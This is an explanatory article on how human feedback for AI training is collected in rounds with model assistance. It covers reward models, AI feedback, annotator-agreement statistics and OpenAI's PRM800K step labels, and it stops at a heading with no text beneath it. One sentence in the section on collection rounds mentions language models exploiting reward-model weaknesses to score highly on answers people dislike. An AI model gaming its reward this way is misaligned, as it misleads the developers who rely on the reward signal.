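# Staged, model-assisted collection of human feedback on AI outputs

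## What is collected, and why it is collected in stages

Human feedback is a person's judgement of something an AI model has produced, such as which of two answers is better, whether an outline drawn on a photograph follows the object, or where a calculation goes wrong. Developers use these judgements to train and test models. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known when ChatGPT was released in 2022. A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. At that point it is fluent but not much use for answering questions. RLHF then makes it more likely to give the answers people prefer.

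A single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o costs less than a cent, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026). This price difference explains the appeal of staged pipelines. People label first, often with a model's help. Developers then train a model on those labels, and the model takes on more of the labelling as it improves.

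### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a tap fills a bath in 12 minutes, the drain empties a full bath in 20, and someone asks a model how long the bath takes to fill with both open. Answer A calculates that the tap adds 1/12 of a bath per minute and the drain removes 1/20, leaving a net gain of 1/30, so the bath fills in 30 minutes. Answer B has a friendlier tone, but it subtracts 12 from 20 and gets 8 minutes, which is less time than the tap takes alone.

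In a comparison, the annotator says which answer is better, and the two answers with that label form a preference pair. Many interfaces also have the annotator record how much better it is. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. A rating scores each answer separately, perhaps 5 for A and 2 for B. An accept/reject decision gives less detail than a rating, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply collect similar feedback. The annotator could also write a correction, replacing B's subtraction of times with a subtraction of rates, or a critique, which explains what B got wrong. Step labels mark each line of the working, so B's restatement of the two times is labeled "correct" and its subtraction "incorrect".

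These judgements carry different amounts of information. A comparison records only which answer the annotator preferred. If the annotator had compared B with an answer of 240 minutes, they might well have chosen B, and the training data would have recorded a win for a wrong answer. A comparison also does not show whether A won because of its arithmetic or despite its tone. Critiques and step labels locate the fault, but only if the annotator finds it, which can take most of the working time on a long proof or a large program. Comparisons became the default largely because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

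Some projects collect several forms of feedback at once. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should keep private, each annotator compares two responses and gives a reason for the overall choice. The annotator also marks whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needed, and describes any leak or omission. Collecting this much detail limits the number of annotators per prompt, which averages 2.47 for training prompts.

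### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can ask a person to judge every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the comparisons, usually a language model with its output layer changed so that it returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

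If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is about 0.73. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the score difference is 2.7 times as large. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore changes the model more than one that confirms it. This helps when the label is right, but it also means that careless labels do damage out of proportion to their number.

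The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model. One is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on people's preferences (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). It still needs the preference pairs.

### Why collection runs in rounds

A reward model learns from annotators' judgements of a language model's outputs. Once training has changed the language model, the reward model has to score answers unlike those in its data. The language model may also learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, getting high scores for answers that people would not like. The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the new model's outputs.

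Meta's work on *Llama 2* (2023) is the classic published example. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the model, chose one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in weekly batches. As the reward model improved, Meta could train better chat models, and it gathered new comparisons on the latest version's outputs before each new round of tuning. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, and the chat model went through five RLHF versions.

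For most of those versions, the team sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them with its best reward model, and trained the chat model on the highest-scoring ones. Through the reward model, annotators' choices in one round therefore determined what annotators saw in the next. Up to the third version, the team took the training answers only from the preceding version, and the third version was worse at writing rhymed poems than earlier ones. The team dealt with this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions.

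Old comparisons also kept some value. Meta first trained its reward models on public preference datasets, built on other models' outputs, and kept them in the mixture after finding that they did no harm. The argument for collecting in rounds therefore mainly supports adding new labels, and much less discarding old ones. Lambert considers feedback on a closely related model's outputs particularly important, but concedes that the need for it is poorly documented. He bases his view partly on early Claude and Llama 2 reports that describe repeated rounds.

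The Llama 2 results also give an early hint about which labels a model can take over. On test pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", the helpfulness reward model picked the same answer 80.7% of the time. On pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", the rate was 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. People also agreed less with one another on the close pairs, so part of the drop is due to the difficulty of the comparison rather than the model.

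A more mundane reason for stages is that they let a developer find misunderstandings before paying for all the data. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data, which costs about $500,000 at the small end, as weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers use the first batches to calibrate the instructions and expect to discard more of them than of later ones.

### Four degrees of automation

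People made all of Llama 2's comparisons without seeing a model's opinion. Later pipelines use models for more of the work.

| Who labels | What the model does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Produces the outputs under judgement | Every label |
| People with model help | Proposes a label, drafts a correction or points to possible errors | Every label, after seeing the model's contribution |
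| People on selected items only | Labels most items; its scores or disagreements help to pick out the doubtful ones | The labels on those items, and the rule for picking them |
| Models alone, with audits | Labels everything | The instructions, the labels in a random audit sample, and whether the model may continue |

Labelling by people alone is still in use where the label has to serve as a reference. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators read pairs of anonymised research reports side by side, chose one, and gave their main reason in one to three sentences. Before starting they had to reach at least 80% agreement with gold labels, that is, labels that a person has made or verified. (Raw percentages of this kind can flatter annotators, for reasons that belong to the measurement of agreement.)

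The amount of help from models varies. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, LLM judges (large language models prompted to rate or compare outputs) produced the preference labels, and people then verified all of them. The check mattered because the benchmark would be used to grade other language models, which might score well simply by sharing the judges' preferences. However, people verifying a suggested label may drift towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

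Having a person check every model label also saves only some labour, because the person still has to read every item. Routing, which decides item by item whether a person or a model supplies the label, saves more. Lambert reports that later research, using evaluations broad enough to include reasoning tasks, found the best balance in sending a set of hard items to people and most of the rest to a model. This approach depends on recognising the hard items. If the model is wrong but confident, the item never reaches a person. A random audit sample, which people label independently of the model, helps guard against this because it includes items that no one had reason to doubt.

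### AI feedback and its early results

AI feedback consists of labels given by a model instead of a person. Lambert treats Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) as the earliest documented large-scale use of such data in RLHF. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model used a principle to criticise and revise its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In the second, a model read a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and picked the better answer. The researchers then ran RLHF as usual, using these choices as preference pairs.

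The result was a fairly harmless assistant trained without any human labels for harms. People now shaped its behavior on harms through the wording of the principles rather than through individual labels, so the researchers could change the objective by editing the principles and generating new labels, without going back to annotators. *Constitutional AI* presents the method as a partial replacement for human feedback, and "no human labels" applies only to harmfulness.

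In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on AI labels with training on human labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) performed comparably to RLHF on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It also beat a supervised baseline when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained, and even when the two were the same checkpoint.

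A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that a model does. How closely the two match is a separate question from how the mismatch affects the trained model. Lee and colleagues' headline finding of "comparable" performance concerns the trained model, and is weaker evidence about the labels themselves. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a later experiment with pairs of answers from two small models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Labels from GPT-4o led to similar performance after training as labels from a rule that always preferred the larger model's answer without looking at either one, except on one chat benchmark. If training can do that well on labels so crude, good results after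 training are not proof that a labeller judges as people do.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but a bias shared by every label remains, and a model trained on a larger dataset learns it more firmly.

### What developers disclose about current practice

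Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that leading laboratories still treat such data as a competitive advantage. Reports from 2025 and 2026 give some details.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA trained on three sources: HelpSteer3, its own human preference dataset; a subset of human votes from Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers; and a synthetic set of safety examples. The account of that training does not give the proportions of the three. The reward model is generative, meaning it writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. Each subsequent training batch has 128 prompts with 16 answers each,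 and the reward model compares each answer with the next in a ring, making 2,048 comparisons per batch without a person involved. Human labels enter only through the reward model's own training.

NVIDIA then reused the same data mixture for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The human judgements in it therefore predate the model they helped to train, which is hard to reconcile with the case for collecting fresh feedback in every round. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several papers to support the view that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. If that holds, older labels would be less of a problem than they were for Llama 2.

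The Allen Institute for AI moved further from human judgement in *Olmo 3* (2025), extending the delta-learning idea. It paired a model's completion with a deliberately worse one, so the way each pair was made determined its preference label. Some teams still use human judgement in testing. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere had annotators compare its model's answers with competitors', and ran the same kind of comparison on an earlier checkpoint to see what the final training stage had added.

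*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes perhaps the largest shift. For tasks whose answers are hard to verify, the method drops the separate scalar reward model. The language model being trained judges answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. According to the report, this design achieves superior performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The method description does not give the number of annotations or their share of the final training signal.

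## How annotator agreement and label quality are measured

The 80% entry threshold for annotators of research reports was measured by percent agreement, the simplest measure. This is the number of items on which two labellers gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. Its weakness is that labellers would agree some of the time even if they never read the answers.

Agreement rates depend on how many options people choose from, because guessers would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people picked the best of four texts, the authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on two-way comparisons. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the two results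 are almost the same (0.35/0.75 = 0.47 and 0.23/0.50 = 0.46).

Statistics for chance-corrected agreement all make an adjustment of this kind. They differ mainly in what they count as chance.

### Cohen's kappa on 100 preference pairs

Cohen's kappa suits two annotators who sort the same items into unordered categories. It takes chance to be the agreement they would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but ignored the items:

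kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 preference pairs.

| | Annotator 2 chose A | Annotator 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Annotator 1 chose B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 75 pairs. If they chose independently at the same rates, they would both pick A in 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both pick B in 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so chance agreement is 0.51. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

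The raw agreement of 0.75 includes an unknown amount of agreement by chance. The chance-corrected score of 0.49 doesn't show whether the 25 disagreements were close calls or clear mistakes, or which annotator was right. With 100 pairs, a rough 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 0.32 to 0.66, which covers everything from "fair" to "substantial" on the verbal scale that many papers use. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting such intervals and notes that researchers do not universally accept the scale's cut-offs.

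### When one label is rare

Safety labels are often unevenly split between "safe" and "unsafe." Suppose the two annotators check another 100 answers. Both say "safe" for 90 and "unsafe" for 2, and they disagree on 8, with each annotator saying "safe" for 4 of those. Agreement is 0.92. But each annotator says "safe" 94% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is only 0.29.

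With two labels, prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 0.5, regardless of how often the annotators use each label. It equals twice the observed agreement minus one, which is 0.84 here.

At least one annotator flagged ten of the answers, but both flagged only two of those. None of these figures shows this overlap, which is what a safety team would most want to know, and PABAK is especially bad at revealing it. If each annotator had flagged 6% of the answers at random, they would have agreed on 89% of all answers, and PABAK would have been 0.77, while kappa would have been zero.

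Kappa has the opposite fault. It can be very low when nearly every item gets the same label, even if annotators almost always agree. In *AVCORP* (2026), a study of how AI models reason in a deception game, two annotators each passed all 200 reasoning traces on one criterion, and an LLM judge passed 199. Each annotator agreed with the judge on 199 of the 200 traces, but kappa was zero because an annotator who gives every item the same label provides no evidence that they can tell items apart.

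A milder case appears in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where experts judged whether points in reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of points from human reviewers and 87.6% of points from AI reviewers, but the kappas were 0.12 and 0.47. Gwet's AC1, an alternative whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one label dominates, was 0.81 and 0.84. A reader who saw only the kappas would think the experts had agreed far more often on the AI reviews.

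However, Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that AC1 and PABAK can both be positive when annotators label independently at the same skewed rates. They advise choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting the raw agreement and label frequencies beside it. They also suggest checking agreement on each label separately. In the safety example, this is much more informative than another overall coefficient because it shows that the annotators' "safe" labels match 96% of the time and their "unsafe" labels 33% of the time.

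### Ratings, panels and missing labels

Cohen's kappa treats all disagreements equally, which makes little sense for ratings. Weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement. Its quadratic version, common in preference datasets, penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. On a scale from −3 ("response 1 is much better") to 3 ("response 2 is much better"), a disagreement between −3 and 3 is penalized nine times as heavily as one between −1 and 1. But scores of 1 and 3 are penalized as heavily as −1 and 1, even though only the first pair of annotators prefers the same response.

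Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among a panel of annotators. It calculates the share of annotator pairs that match on each item, then averages this share over all items. A two-to-one split among three people scores one third, because only one of the three pairs matches. It estimates chance agreement from the pooled label frequencies. Every item needs the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it accepts any number of annotators, missing data and different kinds of labels. It equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. For two annotators with complete unordered data, alpha is not quite equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although James says it is. Alpha pools the two annotators' label frequencies, as Fleiss' kappa does, and then adds a small-sample correction. On the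 100 preference pairs the difference is trivial, with Cohen's kappa at 0.490, the pooled version at 0.488 and alpha at 0.491.

| Statistic | Data it suits | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories, as a first look | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, unordered categories | Can fall sharply when one label dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators, ordered ratings | Depends on the penalties |
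| Fleiss' kappa | Panels of equal size, unordered categories | Also sensitive to rare labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, gaps, categories or scales | Depends on the chosen distance |

The choice of statistic usually matters more than it did on the 100 pairs. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated 168 images, and the same ratings gave an average pairwise agreement of 0.576, a weighted kappa of 0.531 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.350.

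Checklists create another problem because every box that nobody ticks can count as agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators checked a news sentence for 31 kinds of bias. The first annotator ticked two kinds, neither of which the others ticked, but agreement over the whole checklist was still 89%. Adding irrelevant boxes would raise it further.

### The ceiling that noise puts on accuracy

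Disagreement among annotators also limits the score that a model can get when its developers test it against human labels. Suppose that each comparison has one right answer, and that two annotators each find it with probability q, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q and taking the solution above one half gives q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For agreement of 73%, q is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 84%. A perfect labeller would match a single annotator only when that annotator was right, and so would score about 84% on this test.

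A model's agreement with annotators can exceed the annotators' agreement with each other, because two annotators both add noise, while a perfect labeller adds none. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, although people often treat the agreement rate as the limit.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of a weaker model's true accuracy. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, applied it to judgements with three possible labels. The annotators agreed pairwise 71.7% of the time, which implied that each was right about 84% of the time. The model matched a human 60.3% of the time, and the correction raised this to an estimated 68.9%. To check the noise model, the researchers used it to predict how often all three annotators would agree, and the result was close to the observed 59%.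 This check would not test the model if there were only two labels, because three annotators would then either all agree or split two to one, and the pairwise rate would already determine how often they were unanimous.

The derivation assumes that annotators make errors independently, but people often make the same ones. Two annotators who both favour longer answers, for example, will agree more often because they share errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) allows for errors that tend to coincide and shows that average accuracy is at most the square root of the mean agreement rate, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. If different annotators agree 73% of the time, this upper bound is 93% for two annotators and approaches 85% for a large panel. The paper gives no lower bound. Annotators who all follow the same bad guideline could agree perfectly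 and still be wrong, so agreement alone cannot establish that labels are valid.

The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of the pairs are so clear that every annotator gets them right, and the other 54% are so close that every annotator guesses at random. Agreement is still 73%, but each annotator is now right only 73% of the time, so the ceiling is 73% rather than 84%.

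Repeated labels help to tell these cases apart. On part of the data for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label from three labellers agreed 77% of the time. Independent errors at a constant rate would have raised agreement to about 79%, while random guessing on the hard items would not have raised it at all. The observed rise is closer to what independent errors would produce, but the margins of error are a few points, so a mixture of the two is still possible.

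The most important assumption is that one right answer exists. If 60% of people want a short answer to a prompt and 40% want a long one, two random annotators will agree 52% of the time, even though nobody is making a mistake. The formula then gives q = 60%, which is the size of the majority rather than any annotator's accuracy.

Sometimes there may be no stable majority. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) describes datasets in which listeners compared synthetic voices. On an older dataset with many audible faults, individual listeners matched the majority 88.7% of the time. On recent commercial systems the figure was 76.4%, even though the calculation included only pairs with a clear majority. Each pair of recent clips had fifteen listeners, and when the researchers split the listeners into random halves, the two halves' majorities agreed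 53% of the time, compared with 81% for the older data. If this pattern holds for other outputs, annotators will agree less as models improve, even if the annotators are as good as before.

### Agreement in real feedback datasets

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported that its training labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate group, which had not taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. This was not a controlled test of screening, but it is a reason not to assume that a qualification test raises agreement.

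*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure for Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which under the simple noise model would mean each person was right about 75% of the time. Anthropic had not filtered workers by agreement, and it assessed the most prolific ones mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were.

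Newer agreement figures for unfiltered judgements are not obviously higher. *HREF* (2024) collected four preferences on each of 1,752 pairs of answers to instructions. Average leave-one-out agreement, which compares each annotator with the others, was 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across task types.

For *TASTE* (2026), groups of five designers compared AI-generated graphic designs, and on average 74.1% of the group sided with the majority. *TASTE* treats this figure as the accuracy of one rater against the other four, but its formula counts the rater's own vote in the majority. Five people tossing coins would average 69% by the same formula, so 74.1% is only about five percentage points above chance.

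Annotator agreement appears to be much higher in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 preference samples covering general questions, science and mathematics, code, and languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Each sample went to three to five annotators, who chose one of six levels of preference or said that neither response was valid. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science tasks and software engineering experience for code.

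The kappa depends on how the scores were filtered as well as on the strict recruitment. For each sample, the team kept only the three scores that agreed most with each other, and it dropped the sample if those three still differed by more than two points. For instance, scores of −3, 1, 2 and 2 become 1, 2 and 2, which removes the score of the person who strongly preferred the other response.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes the previous dataset, reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. The same two filters raised it to 0.843, and removing samples with an average near zero raised it to 0.878, although no annotator changed their ratings. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 should therefore be compared with the filtered figures, not with 0.489.

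Filters of this kind can produce high agreement even from random scores. If three annotators picked at random from the six scores, the two-point rule would keep 60 of the 216 combinations, and weighted kappa calculated from the scores in those 60 would be about 0.83. The real preferences were evidently much better than random, because the rule removed only about 10% of the samples, compared with 72% for random scores. But the rule gets easier to satisfy with more annotators, and with five it cannot remove any sample, because at least three people must favour the same response and their scores can differ by at most two.

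The filtered data may still be better for training. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the ratings that accompany those preferences, reports that the vendor and the research team excluded about half of all annotations. A reward model built from Llama 3 70B and trained on the remaining data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. The same base model scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. The newer dataset also contained better and more varied responses, so filtering cannot account for the whole improvement.

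The rare-label problem also appears in *HelpSteer2*. Agreement was 0.791 on helpfulness but only 0.428 on coherence. Almost all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for annotators to agree about.

### Controlling quality and combining labels

Developers can improve label quality before, during and after labelling. They can write better instructions, test candidate annotators against gold labels, or ask for degrees and work experience. They can then collect several labels per item, adding extra ones where they are most useful. For HelpSteer2, three annotators rated each response, and two more rated it only if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, so the average was only 3.41 annotators per response.

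Removing poor annotators works best when a few people cause most of the problems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's judgements varied on similar items, compared with random answering. Most people were more consistent than random, but inconsistency varied gradually across the whole population, with no separate group of "bad" annotators. This fits *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help.

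Taking a majority vote reduces the effect of individual annotators' mistakes, but not of a bias they share. If three annotators are each right 84% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 93% of the time.

The vote also gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates and the true labels together. It usually starts with the majority labels and calculates how often each annotator gives each label when the true label appears to be A and when it appears to be B. It then recalculates the probability of each true label, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

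Suppose three annotators have estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, and labels A and B are equally likely beforehand. The most accurate annotator chooses A and the other two choose B. The vote for A favours it by 9 to 1, while each vote for B favours it by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for A, so the model gives A an 80% probability even though most annotators chose B.

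Estimating each annotator's errors requires enough labels from each person, which is difficult with thousands of annotators who do a few tasks each. The model also assumes that each item has a true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. As a result, it can't easily distinguish someone with consistent minority tastes from someone who makes mistakes.

### Careless errors and real differences

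Whether a dissenting label is an error depends partly on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles, in which annotators extend the developer's own judgement, provide independent evidence about some question, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. A label that departs from the developer's rules is an error in the first role, but in the third it may give the developer information it needs.

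In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of real disagreements between annotators. They studied all the individual annotations in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. Without the usual filtering, weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. After setting aside pairs where every annotator had chosen a tie or only a slight preference, they found opposing preferences in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref.

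Zhang and colleagues then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences over length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, and unclear prompts to about a fifth of each. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server; one response described itself as a server, while the other began to act like one. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, appeared in only 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 14% of the MultiPref cases. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes.

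This is good evidence that disagreement is more than noise, but the exact shares are less certain. When three of the researchers tested the scheme by labelling the causes for 50 new examples from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. Preferring longer answers can also be a shortcut, and an annotator who rewards a longer answer for looking thorough, without reading it, would be hard to distinguish from one who wanted the detail.

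Going back to the same annotators gives a more direct test. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses data in which annotators explained their labels and later judged whether their own explanations made sense. Under one of the paper's definitions, a label is an error only if the person who gave it later rejects the explanation. This avoids counting unusual but stable views as mistakes, but it misses any mistake that the annotator still believes.

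Annotators sometimes disagree because of how the question is asked. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two people can see the same usefulness and the same risk in an answer but weigh them differently, and a single overall label doesn't show that this is why they disagree.

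Reward models tend to lose this distinction. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an openly available reward model. It gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.84 when annotators clearly agreed on a winner, and still gave it 0.76 when most annotators had called a tie. The researchers also trained models that predict a spread of possible rewards instead of one number, and these were better at detecting pairs on which people disagreed.

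## PRM800K: choosing which reasoning steps people should judge

Annotators have less room for differences of taste when they judge mathematics than when they choose between two chatbot answers, because a step in a calculation usually either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. The main work is finding a step that doesn't follow. PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023, was an attempt to use annotators' reading time well. They labelled individual steps, and a reward model helped pick the solutions they read.

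### Marking steps instead of answers

Suppose a van drives 60 km at 40 km/h and returns the same way at 60 km/h, and someone asks a model for the average speed. The model writes:

1. The outward trip takes 60/40 = 1.5 hours.
2. The return trip takes 60/60 = 1 hour.
3. The van covers 60 km in total.
4. Its average speed is 60/2.5 = 24 km/h.

The van covers 120 km, so the right answer is 48 km/h. Outcome supervision marks only the final answer. A computer can do this by comparing 24 with 48, but the label applies to the whole solution. Process supervision labels each step, so an annotator marks the first two as correct and the third as incorrect. A reward model trained on final-answer labels is an outcome reward model (ORM), and one trained on step labels is a process reward model (PRM).

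Step 4 is awkward to label because the division is correct but uses the wrong distance. Many projects avoid this problem by ignoring everything after the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, labels each solution with the position of its first wrong step, because correctness may become ambiguous after that. Under this convention, outcome and process supervision give the same information about a correct solution, but process supervision also locates the first mistake in a wrong one.

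Checking the answer can also miss bad reasoning. If two mistakes cancel out and the solution ends with 48 km/h, an automatic check passes it.

### How OpenAI collected the labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) used one fixed model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, to write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful, and let the researchers decide later how to treat them.

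In the first phase, annotators judged several alternative continuations at each step. This was slow and the alternatives were often repetitive, so the phase supplied only about 5% of the labels. In the second phase, annotators read complete solutions over ten rounds. For each round, the team generated many solutions per problem, ranked them with its current best PRM, and showed annotators the highest-ranked ones whose final answers were wrong. The team retrained the PRM on the new labels between rounds.

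OpenAI screened annotators with test questions and gave them more quality-control questions as they worked. It excluded the quality-control labels from training, along with labels from tasks that annotators could not complete. This reduced nearly 1.1 million labels to about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

### Why convincing wrong solutions are useful

Lightman and colleagues call the solutions they selected "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gives the four steps about the van 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.96, the product is 0.88 and the solution ranks highly. But its answer is wrong, so the PRM has missed at least one error.

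As with preference pairs, the labels that contradict the model's prediction change it most. Marking step 3 as incorrect gives a loss of about 3.0 if the PRM had put the chance of an error there at 5%, compared with 0.05 if it had put the chance at 95%. Random sampling produces many solutions whose errors the PRM already detects and many correct ones it already rates highly. Annotators are therefore given solutions that the PRM rates highly but whose final answers are wrong. The answer key shows that such a solution contains an error, the high score shows that the PRM missed it, and the annotator finds it.

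This only works when someone knows the correct final answer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) instead trains an ensemble of PRMs and selects solutions on which their predictions are uncertain. This doesn't require an answer key, but it could miss an error that every model scores as correct with high confidence. Two later projects, Skywork-Reward-V2 and RLTHF, apply the idea to preference data by looking for a reward model's errors or for doubtful labels.

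Selection also makes the solutions unrepresentative of what the generator normally writes. About 85% of the solutions in phase one ended correctly, compared with about 13% in phase two. For this reason, Lightman and colleagues considered it problematic to train an ORM on PRM800K's solutions alone. The filter also rarely picks solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, since it selects for wrong answers. A PRM may therefore be trained on few of the cases where checking the answer is least useful.

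### What the labels and the selection achieved

The main test used 500 MATH problems that the team had kept out of training. For each problem, a reward model chose one of 1,860 solutions, and a computer checked the answer. The PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote over the final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

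These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM was trained on a different dataset, about ten times as large and without the deliberate selection of wrong solutions. Repeating the human labelling under several conditions would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM instead of people to label training data for smaller reward models. When they trained these models on identical solutions and varied only the type of label, step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

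The researchers used the same substitute to estimate the gain from selection. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then chose a set in which 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, and the large PRM labelled this set. The team compared the slopes of lines fitted to the results and estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

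No one measured this gain with people. The labels came from the large PRM, which is not affected by fatigue and had been trained on convincing wrong solutions, so it may have been unusually good at labelling more of them. The estimate also counts solutions rather than hours, so much of the saving would disappear if a subtle error took a person twice as long to find as an obvious one.

The evidence for retraining the selector is even weaker. When Lightman and colleagues tried this in the small-scale experiments, training became unstable and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help but acknowledged that they had no concrete evidence for this, even though phase two had relied on retraining.

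### Labelling steps by finishing the solution many times

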